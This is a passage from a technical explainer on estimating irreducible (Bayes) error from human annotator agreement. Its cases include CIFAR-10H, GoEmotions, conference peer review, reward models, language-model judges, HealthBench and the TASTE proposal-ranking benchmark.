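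Labelling more items does not reduce this bias. A million items with three labels each would still give 10% for the mixed dataset, with a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong estimate. With 10,000 labels in total, labelling 5,000 mixed-dataset items twice each would give an estimate 10 points too low. Labelling 200 items with 50 labels each would reduce the bias to about 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. For ranking two models, however, single labels on more items work better.

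Ishida and colleagues give an unbiased version for evaluators who know which class is more likely for each item. It averages the share of annotators who chose the less likely class, even when that share is above one half, and it works with a single label per item. But knowing the more likely class of every item is the same as having the best classifier's answers, so the method only measures that classifier's error. The held-out vote replaces this knowledge with a guess from the other annotators, and its wrong guesses make the estimate too high.

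### How large the bias can be

Ushio and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimate is never too high on average, and they limit how far it can fall short. For an item with class probability η and m labels, the average shortfall is at most the smaller of

η(1 − η)/(m × |2η − 1|) and √(π/(2m))

The first expression shrinks in proportion to 1/m. It is small when one label is clearly likelier, but it grows without bound as η approaches one half, where the second expression applies instead. The second shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m. This explains why ten labels are plenty for the even dataset, while the coin-flip items in the mixed dataset still cause a noticeable bias with 50. The limit is cautious, allowing a shortfall of 17.7 points for a coin-flip item with 50 labels, about three times the actual 5.6.

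An evaluator does not know η for each item, so Ushio and colleagues also derive a limit on the bias that needs only m and an upper bound on R*, such as the error of a good model. They apply it to CIFAR-10H, whose 10,000 images each have about 50 labels, after merging the ten classes into two. A Vision Transformer has an error of 0.05% on the two-class task, so the bias is at most 0.276 percentage points.

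Ushio and colleagues report that the earlier formula from Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 0.557. That limit is uninformative because a two-class Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. The formula that Ishida and colleagues print has an extra factor of 2 and gives about 0.42, which is hardly more useful. The earlier limit also grew with the number of items, unlike the new one.

However, the 0.05% is the model's error on CIFAR-10's original labels, while the soft labels come from CIFAR-10H's annotators. The limit on the bias requires an upper bound on R* for the annotators' labels. That R* is probably above 0.05%, because the plug-in estimate from those labels is higher and is not biased upwards. If the upper bound were 1%, the same formula would allow a bias of about 1.4 points.

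### How a model's error fell below the estimate

The mismatch between the two sets of labels became apparent when Ishida and colleagues compared the test errors of four image classifiers with the Bayes error they had estimated from CIFAR-10H. They split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts, or land against water and sky. Newer classifiers made fewer errors, and the newest, the Vision Transformer, had a test error below the estimated Bayes error in all four versions, which should be impossible. A shortage of labels could not explain this, because it would make the estimate too low.

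Ishida and colleagues first doubted the model's score. CIFAR-10's test set contains copies and near-copies of training pictures, which a model can classify correctly by memorizing. They tested the same classifiers on ciFAIR-10, which replaces those pictures, and on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set designed to resemble the original. The Vision Transformer's error rose slightly on ciFAIR-10 and much more on CIFAR-10.1, which suggests some overfitting, but it remained below the estimated Bayes error on both.

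The original CIFAR-10 labels contain information from the full-size pictures, while CIFAR-10H's annotators saw only the shrunken ones. The annotators' greater uncertainty raised the estimate.

Ishida and colleagues rescored the models against the annotators' labels to make the models' error comparable with the estimated Bayes error. For each test picture, they drew one label at random, with each label's probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it, and repeated this 20 times. The Vision Transformer's error rose to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. They concluded that the model had reached, or was about to reach, the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H.

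Apart from random variation in the drawn labels, no model's rescored error can be below the estimate, whether or not the estimate is close to R*. If 80% of annotators call a picture a cat and 20% a ship, a model that answers "cat" will differ from a randomly drawn label 20% of the time, and a model that answers "ship" will differ 80% of the time. The lowest possible error on a picture is therefore the minority share, and the estimator averages these shares. The informative part is the gap between a model's rescored error and the estimate, which comes entirely from pictures where the model disagrees with most annotators. That gap was small for the Vision Transformer.

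Ishida and colleagues also collected several labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of clothes and accessories, and called the result Fashion-MNIST-H. They merged the ten classes into two (shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses against everything else) and estimated a Bayes error of 3.48% (95% confidence interval ±0.08 percentage points). A ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, had an error of 3.85% against labels drawn at random from the annotators' labels, so a better model could remove only about a tenth of the network's errors. The researchers had trained it on the original labels without the usual techniques for improving accuracy, and they expected that a more careful effort could close some of the gap.

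### Calibrating the soft labels

Rescoring changes the task to fit the annotators. To estimate the Bayes error for the original labels, an evaluator has to correct the soft labels instead. Ushio and colleagues do this with isotonic calibration, an existing method for turning a classifier's scores into probabilities. For each item, it needs one soft label and one label of the kind the evaluator wants to predict. For CIFAR-10, these are the CIFAR-10H shares and the original label.

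The method has three steps:

1. Sort the items by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with a sequence of probabilities that never decreases and is as close as possible to the original labels, which count as 0 or 1. "Close" means that the sum of the squared differences is as small as possible.
3. Average the smaller of each new probability and its complement, as in the direct estimator.

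Step 2 starts with the original labels in sorted order and, wherever a value is higher than the next one, replaces both with their average. If the result is out of order with a neighbouring value, the step includes that value in the average too. The table shows this for eight pictures, where 1 stands for "animal".

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who said "animal" | 10% | 20% | 35% | 40% | 55% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
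| Original label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only pictures 4 and 5 are out of order, so they both get a probability of 0.5. The raw shares give an estimated Bayes error of 27.5%, and the calibrated probabilities give 12.5%. The original labels alone would have given an estimate of zero, because there is only one per picture. Calibration avoids this by pooling the labels of pictures that the annotators found similarly doubtful.

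Eight items are far too few in practice. Ushio and colleagues prove that the calibrated estimate approaches R* as the number of items grows, but their bound on its error shrinks only as the inverse cube root of that number, so halving the bound takes eight times as many items.

The proof assumes that an item with a higher true probability also has a higher soft label. Annotators may be too cautious, too confident, or biased towards one class, as long as this order holds. Shrinking the pictures could disrupt the order. A photograph that plainly shows a cat at full size might look like a ship when reduced to a few pixels, and it would then get a soft label similar to those of ships.

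Soft labels based on a limited number of annotators will also put some items in the wrong order by chance. Ushio and colleagues extend their guarantee to such noise, but it then allows an additional error that is proportional to the noise and that more items cannot remove. In simulations where they deliberately disturbed the order, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true value when fewer than 2.5% of item pairs were in the wrong order, and became worse as that share grew. When they also based each soft label on 50 simulated annotators, the estimates from isotonic calibration were fairly close to the true value, but less close than without this added noise.

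Ushio and colleagues show that soft labels can be calibrated and still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Calibration means that, for example, 70% of all items with a soft label of 70% belong to class 1. If a classifier can perfectly tell apart two equally common classes, R* is zero. If every item in this task is given a soft label of 50%, the labels are perfectly calibrated, since half of the items belong to class 1, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%.

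Calibrated soft labels give the lowest error possible for a classifier that uses only the soft label and not the item. Since discarding information cannot lower the Bayes error, this error is never below R*, but it can be far above it. If the soft labels rank the items correctly by true class probability, no relevant information is lost and the two are equal. Ranking mistakes mix items that a good classifier could separate, which raises the estimate.

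On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected soft labels gave estimates well above the errors of existing models on the original labels. Isotonic calibration and most of the alternatives that Ushio and colleagues tried brought the estimates down to plausible levels. But histogram binning, which sorts items into groups by soft label and uses the share of class 1 in each group, still gave a Fashion-MNIST estimate substantially above the model's test error when it used 25 groups.

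### Three labels per item and many classes

With more than two classes, the plug-in estimate is the average over items of 1 minus the largest label share. *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) extends Ishida and colleagues' theory to this case. It also adds a method for removing noise from the soft labels and a version of the estimate less sensitive to outliers, which divides the items into groups and takes the median of the groups' averages.

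The bias is often worse with more classes. If three annotators choose at random between two classes, the plug-in estimate for the item averages 25%, while the true error is 50%. With seven classes, the estimate averages 53%, while the true error is 86%.

Inoshita shows how much this matters for GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 texts that annotators labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each text has only 3.4 annotators on average. Inoshita merged the labels into seven classes and estimated the Bayes error against a random annotator's label in several ways. One was the plug-in estimate, and another was an empirical Bayes method, which estimates how common each pattern of agreement is across the whole collection and uses this to interpret the few labels on each text. If three annotators all say "joy", the plug-in estimate of the error for that text is zero, while the empirical Bayes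 estimate is higher because a fourth annotator might disagree. The last method, NSB, is named after its inventors' initials. It corrects more strongly for small samples and gives the upper end of the range.

Inoshita also simulated data with a known Bayes error of 26.1% to test each method's accuracy. The last two columns show each method's average error on these data.

| Method | Estimated Bayes error, GoEmotions | Average error in simulation, three labels | Average error in simulation, five labels |
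|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 25.8% | −7.2 points | −4.4 points |
| Empirical Bayes | 37.9% | +0.1 points | +0.3 points |
| NSB | 39.1% | +6.4 points | +4.0 points |

In 100 simulated datasets, neither the plug-in method's 95% confidence interval nor NSB's ever contained the true value. Such intervals reflect the uncertainty from a limited number of items, but not the bias from few labels per item. The true value always lay between the two methods' estimates. Empirical Bayes did best, but the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that it assumes, so it could do worse on real data.

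These differences determine whether a model appears to have room for improvement. For a public emotion classifier with an error of 38.8%, Inoshita calculated the irreducible share of that error, which is the estimated Bayes error divided by the model's error. To avoid using the same labels twice, Inoshita estimated the Bayes error from about half of each text's annotators and scored the model against the others. The irreducible share was about 0.52 with the plug-in estimate and between 0.90 and 1.03 with the other two methods. It fell to 0.38 when Inoshita also subtracted an estimate of annotators' random mistakes from the plug-in figure. The same model could therefore be near its limit or have more than half of its error left to remove. The true Bayes error cannot exceed the model's error, so a share above 1 triggers the warning in Inoshita's rule.

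Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds under the least favourable combination of methods and settings. The only claim that meets this standard is that at least about 33% of this classifier's error is irreducible. The figure is deliberately low, because both the plug-in bias and the correction for mistakes reduce it. In a simulation with similarly few annotators, the correction overestimated the rate of random labels, at 37.5% instead of 21.2%, and the resulting limit was 21.6% when the true Bayes error was 37.3%. The true share could therefore be much higher than 33%. The minimum applies to this classifier, not to the whole dataset, because a less accurate model has more reducible error. For GPT-4o-mini, a small language model with an error of 52.6% on the same texts, the cautious estimate was 28.5%.

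Inoshita also treated each of the 28 labels as a separate yes-or-no question. The direct estimator gave an average Bayes error of 2.74% across the labels, about a quarter below the corrected figure of 3.69%. A simplified version of Ushio and colleagues' calibration also gave 2.74%. Calibration addresses a mismatch between two kinds of label, so it does little when having only three annotators makes the soft labels too extreme.

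Inoshita reports limits from 0.33% for grief to 21.8% for neutral, and describes the emotions with low limits as rare and high in agreement. But annotators chose "grief" only about 0.3% of the time, so a program that always answers "no" would have almost the same error. The low limit for grief therefore reflects how rare the label is, and does not show that the text reveals when an annotator will choose it.

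More labels per item narrow the range. The plug-in and NSB estimates were 10 points apart on a four-class version of GoEmotions, but about 5 points apart on four-level ratings of emotional intensity in BRIGHTER, a dataset with an average of 8.5 annotators per text.

### Two estimates for peer review

Scientific conferences accept or reject each paper with input from several expert reviewers. Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error of this two-class decision for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from its public reviews. For each paper, they averaged the reviewers' scores, giving more weight to reviewers who said they were more confident. They then converted the averages into probabilities of acceptance by fitting an S-shaped curve to the final decisions (Platt scaling), and applied the direct estimator. The estimates for 2017 to 2023 ranged from 6.8% to 9.6%, with no clear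 trend.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, measured the consistency of its reviewing by experiment. In 2021, the organisers secretly duplicated about 10% of the submissions and gave the copies to separate committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. In a smaller experiment in 2014, two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

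The organisers split the reviewers at random between the two copies, so the random-draw model fits better here than for most annotated datasets. The Cover–Hart bound gives a range for the Bayes error of predicting a committee's decision from the paper. The upper end is the disagreement rate, or the error rate of always answering "reject" if that is lower.

| Conference | What the predictor sees | Bayes error |
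|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2017 to 2023 | Reviewers' average score | 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year |
| NeurIPS 2014, 166 papers | The paper | Between 15.3% and 25.9% |
| NeurIPS 2021, 882 papers | The paper | Between 13.3% and 22.7% |
| NeurIPS 2021, without withdrawn papers | The paper | Between 15.8% and 26.2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with ICLR, because Ishida and colleagues left out withdrawn papers. The 882 NeurIPS papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and the published disagreement rate counts these as agreements.

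The NeurIPS figures are higher mainly because they include a source of uncertainty that the ICLR estimate leaves out. A decision depends on which reviewers a paper happens to get and on how the committee interprets their scores. The NeurIPS experiment varied both. The ICLR estimate starts from the scores a paper received, so it includes only the uncertainty in the committee's decision. It assumes that the person in charge of a paper accepts it with a probability that depends only on the average score.

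A paper's score depends heavily on who reviews it. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference. After correcting for some reviewers being stricter than others, they found that half of the variation in scores reflected differences between papers that reviewers agreed on, and the other half was particular to the individual reviewer. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. For the real committees the figure was about 50%, but the experiment was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

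Ushio and colleagues, who extend the ICLR data to 2025, describe the estimate as the probability that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. The data do not support that reading, because the reference labels are the conference's own decisions and nobody knows which papers were good. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees' decisions would be perfectly consistent, so the estimated Bayes error would be zero even though the decisions would not be correct.

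### Estimators that use the inputs

Most methods for estimating the Bayes error need only one label per item, because they use similar items in place of repeated labels. One example is the nearest-neighbour method combined with the Cover–Hart bound. Other methods estimate the density of each class across the input space, or connect all the items with short links and count the links between different classes.

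These methods are cheaper to supply with data, but they depend on a good measure of similarity. They are also hard to check, because nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, get around this by adding noise. Their test, FeeBee, replaces each label with a random one with probability ρ. With K classes, this changes the Bayes error to

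R*(ρ) = R* + ρ(1 − 1/K − R*)

R* is unknown, but it must lie between zero and s, the error of the best existing model. The formula turns these limits into a band for every level of noise. Suppose there are two classes and the best model has an error of 4%. The Bayes error must then be between 0% and 4% without added noise, and between 25% and 27% when half of the labels are random. An estimator that always returns 2% would be inside the first band but far below the second. FeeBee adds up how far an estimator falls outside the band across all noise levels.

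Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on six datasets of images and text. The table gives the results for three of the estimators on five of the datasets, using the most favourable settings for each. A perfect score is 0, and randomly guessing labels gives a score of 1.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour, lower limit | Linked network, lower limit | Kernel density | Nearest neighbour, upper limit |
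|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| SST-2 (phrases from film reviews) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The nearest-neighbour and linked-network methods gave the most dependable lower limits, partly because an evaluator can choose their settings without knowing the true Bayes error. No method was best at both limits. Every method needed the raw inputs to be converted into a more useful form, for example by a pre-trained network. The nearest-neighbour and linked-network methods erred mainly by setting the lower limit too high, an error that better conversions should reduce. A significant part of kernel density's error came from limits that were too low, which makes those limits less informative.

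Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee to compare ways of calibrating annotators' soft labels. They report the average distance outside the band, which is on a different scale. On two-class CIFAR-10, this distance was 0.3 percentage points for isotonic calibration and 2.4 for beta calibration, which fits a particular family of curves. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 0.2 and 8.8 points. Platt scaling did about as well as isotonic calibration on most of the datasets, although its assumptions do not fit soft labels. They leave the reason for this as an open question.

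A good FeeBee score is convincing only if the band is narrow, which requires a strong existing model. On Yelp reviews, where the best known error was 27.8%, a nearest-neighbour method received a perfect score for its lower limit even though it clearly failed to track changes in the Bayes error. The peer-review data have the same problem. No trained model was available to supply an upper limit, so Ushio and colleagues used the error of a reviewer who rejects everything, and nearly every calibration method scored close to zero. The added noise is also uniform, so the test does not show how well an estimator works when annotators make the mistakes they tend to share.

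## What does human agreement say about the limits of today's language models?

Developers increasingly train and test language models on questions that have no answer key, such as which of two replies is more helpful or whether medical advice is adequate. They use people's judgments as the reference labels. Most items get only two or three judgments, too few for a good direct estimate of the Bayes error, so researchers usually compare the model with the human agreement rate instead.

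### Reward models

Many language models learn partly from people's choices. An annotator reads a request with two possible answers and picks the better one. A reward model, a network that gives every answer a score, then learns from many such choices. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores, r(a) and r(b):

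P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores mean that each answer should be chosen half the time, and a difference of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer should be chosen 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. One annotator labels each comparison by choosing between two answers, so the bounds from the agreement rate apply if annotators are interchangeable.

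In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early example, the annotators who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The project's reward models predicted these annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy. Under the random-draw model, the agreement rate is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, which could be as high as 83.6%. The reward models could therefore have had anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points left to gain. Their accuracy fell to 69.6% on annotators whose choices were not in the training data, so they had probably learned some individual tastes as well as general ones.

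MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing language models, provides a later example. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 120 comparisons in which experts picked the better of two conversations or called a tie. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. With three options, this puts the best possible accuracy between 66% and 80%, or between about 58% and 86% after allowing for sampling error. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, gave the majority's answer 68% of the time. It could have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it. (Each comparison had only about two annotators. If a coin flip settles their disagreements, the "majority" of two people is simply one of them picked at random, so the bounds for a single annotator's label still apply.)

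People may barely agree on harder comparisons. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to assess research proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. If the researchers were interchangeable, no model could match a randomly chosen researcher's preference more than about 62% of the time.

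Agreement between annotators doesn't limit the accuracy of a personalised model, however, because some disagreement comes from consistent differences in taste. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% always prefer the longer. Two random annotators agree 52% of the time, and a reward model that gives each answer the same score for every annotator can match at most 60% of choices. A model that also takes the annotator's identity as input can match all of them.

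A reward model can also improve after its accuracy has stopped rising. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer a to answer b. A model that gives this preference a probability of 51% is as accurate as one that gives it 95%, since both pick a. But the first model scores the two answers almost equally, so it is worse for training a language model.

### Language models as judges

Researchers also use language models to grade answers in place of people, and often justify this by showing that the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites two such results. Zheng and colleagues found that model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. That result also comes from MT-Bench, but it excludes ties, which largely explains why it is higher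 than the 66% in Calderon and colleagues' data. Bedi and colleagues found that a jury of language models had a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. A jury averages out some of the random variation in its members' opinions, which a single clinician cannot do.

Calderon and colleagues argue that such comparisons give no clear rule for when a model may replace an annotator, and propose a test:

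1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Check whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The margin reflects the higher cost of human labels, and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
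4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test needs at least three annotators, and Calderon and colleagues suggest having them label 50 to 100 items. They tried it on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, prompted without examples, on the five datasets with a fixed list of labels.

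| Task | Annotators | Agreement between annotators | GPT-4o's match with the majority | Annotators GPT-4o beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 69% | 63% | 75% |
| Better of two conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 66% | 68% | 0% |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 79% | 80% | 100% |
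| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 86% | 90% | 90% |

GPT-4o failed the test on MT-Bench even though its score was above the agreement rate, and passed on the emotional-support task with a score below the agreement rate. One likely reason is that each MT-Bench expert had judged only about 82 items, compared with about 640 for each emotional-support expert. A model that is slightly worse than an expert can pass, but only if there are enough items to show that the difference is smaller than the margin of 0.2. MT-Bench was the only one of the ten datasets on which no model passed with any style of prompt.

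Because of the margin, a model can pass without beating the experts. Suppose three experts always agree and are always right, while a model is wrong on 15% of items. The experts' rate in step 2 is 100% and the model's is 85%, which is above 100% minus the margin. With a few hundred items, the model would pass. Using it may be sensible if experts are expensive, but passing does not mean that the model judges as well as they do.

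Even a perfect result would not show this. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when annotators choose from a fixed list of labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. If most annotators make the same mistake, the best-scoring model makes it too. In the earlier example with concentrated mistakes, a model that copied the majority was right on 87.5% of items, while the annotators were right on 90%. That model would still pass, because it never matches the other annotators less often than the person it replaces does.

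A judge that is more accurate than its annotators can also fail. In the earlier example of the misleading shadow, a model that always calls the shadow cancer is wrong on 8% of scans, while the radiologists, who always call it harmless, are wrong on 12%. But the model disagrees with all of them on the 20% of scans that show the shadow, which is just enough to fail with a margin of 0.2.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a replacement test that does not require the same people to label every item. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that agreement within the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the real-data setups. The test has the same limitation, though. With the radiologists, replacing one member of a three-person panel with the more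 accurate model would lower the average agreement between pairs from 100% to 87%.

Both tests are reasonable if the aim is to get the labels a group of people would have given. Showing that a model has better judgment than the group requires a reference that doesn't come from the group, such as biopsy results.

### Physicians' grades in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer questions about health. Physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria, and these judgments are used to check the model that does the routine grading. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion.

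The reference label is a single physician's "met" or "not met". Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had two graders, so the agreement rate is about 77.5%. Under the random-draw model, the best possible grader would match a physician's label between 77.5% and 87.1% of the time.

Physicians answered "met" 77.0% of the time, so a program that always gives that answer would match 77.0% of the labels. Because this is within half a percentage point of the physicians' agreement rate, reaching that rate doesn't demonstrate medical judgment.

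HealthBench avoids this problem by scoring graders with macro F1, the average of the F-measures for "met" and "not met". A program that always outputs "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the model used for grading, scored 0.709. The published rates imply a score of about 0.68 for one physician graded against another, if all the cases are pooled, so GPT-4.1 seems to do about as well as another physician. HealthBench also reports that agreement between physicians and agreement between the model and physicians both range from 55% to 75%. These are probably not raw agreement rates, because physicians disagreed on at most 30% of cases in each of the seven groups of criteria.

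Borgohain and Mariathas write that physician disagreement "sets a structural ceiling on performance". The agreement rate does not support this, since the best possible accuracy could be almost ten points higher even if the criteria stayed the same. Most cases had only two graders, so the data give little indication of where in the range the best possible accuracy lies.

Their other evidence is a breakdown of the variance in the labels. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the physician for 2.4%, and they attribute the remaining 81.8% to individual cases. But their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder includes differences between cases that physicians agree about. If some answers plainly met a criterion and others plainly did not, the remainder could be large without any disagreement. The overall rates imply that disagreement within cases makes up about 64%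 of the variance, which is still most of it.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusual graders do not explain the disagreement. Simple features of the text, such as its length, poorly predicted which cases physicians would disagree on, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

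Missing context and ambiguous wording look like fixable causes of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked some of the questions as having these problems. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for these as for questions without uncertainty. For questions marked only for real medical uncertainty, the odds were almost the same as for those without any (1.01 times), perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Supplying the missing context would change the task and might lower its Bayes error, so the present level of disagreement is not fixed. The gain would probably be modest, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

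### Judging research proposals

In TASTE, a model has to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. For each question, four researchers scored the three proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner.

Each reference label is one researcher's preference after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if that researcher reported strong confidence about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, 38 of them labeled by a single researcher. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers.

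The human figure is an estimate because 74 of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore simulated a second opinion. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had assessed it but had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. In the 85 pairs they could compare after excluding ties, the two proposals' scores gave the same preference as the label 77.4% of the time.

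Baig and colleagues think this slightly underestimates agreement, because the two scores may come from people who use the scale differently. When they counted only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. The figure also depends on which pairs they removed to keep any proposal from appearing too often. Choosing those pairs at random gave values from 70% to 82%.

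With only 92 pairs, sampling error is large. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70% for Fable 5's score and 68% to 86% for the researchers'. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the 17-point gap is about 4 to 31 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because the pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and four of these appear ten times each. Without the pairs that include those four, the gap falls to about 8 points, well within sampling error.

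| Pairs | Number | Researchers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 77% | 60% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | about 70% | 62% |
| Proposals for different questions | 74 | – | 69% |
| Most second opinions support the label | 63 | – | 64% |
| Most second opinions contradict the label | 16 | – | 56% |

Fable 5's lead over other models is even weaker evidence. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from 41% to 60% and averaged 52%. If all 19 had guessed independently, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60%. Fable 5 may not have been just guessing, though, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time.

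Noisy labels do not seem to be the main reason for the low scores. If Fable 5 usually picked the better proposal but the labels were often wrong, it should do very well where other researchers support the label, but it matched only 64% of those labels.

If the researchers' judgments are independent given the proposals, the best possible accuracy is at least 77%. Agreement gives no upper limit here, because the people who supplied the second opinions are not interchangeable with the confident researcher who supplied the label. The main version of the test also asks models to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' earlier ratings to the prompt, the score of the model Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%. The written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that became good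 at predicting individual preferences could score above 77% without being better at judging research.

The second opinions behind the 77% came from people who had also discussed the proposals with a partner. Before the discussions, agreement on proposals for different questions was only 59%, with the same requirements for confidence and score gap. Discussion may have helped by correcting mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered, which discussion would not necessarily resolve.

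Baig and colleagues also chose their filters partly because those filters raised agreement in the same data. Some of the 77% may therefore be due to chance, and agreement among new researchers could be lower.

Fable 5 did worst on the 18 pairs of proposals for the same question. Its overall score and its 69% on the other pairs imply that it got only about four of the 18 right. Someone guessing at random would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this to models favouring the proposal that better answers the question, although the researchers had been told to give this little weight. Hiding the question raised models' scores on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

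Newer models did not consistently do better. The three highest-scoring models that Baig and colleagues tested, at 58% to 60%, came out in June and July 2026. But seven others from those two months scored between 46% and 52%, while the oldest model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, scored 56%. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs about 95% of the time, so differences of this size are weak evidence of whether models are getting better at the task.
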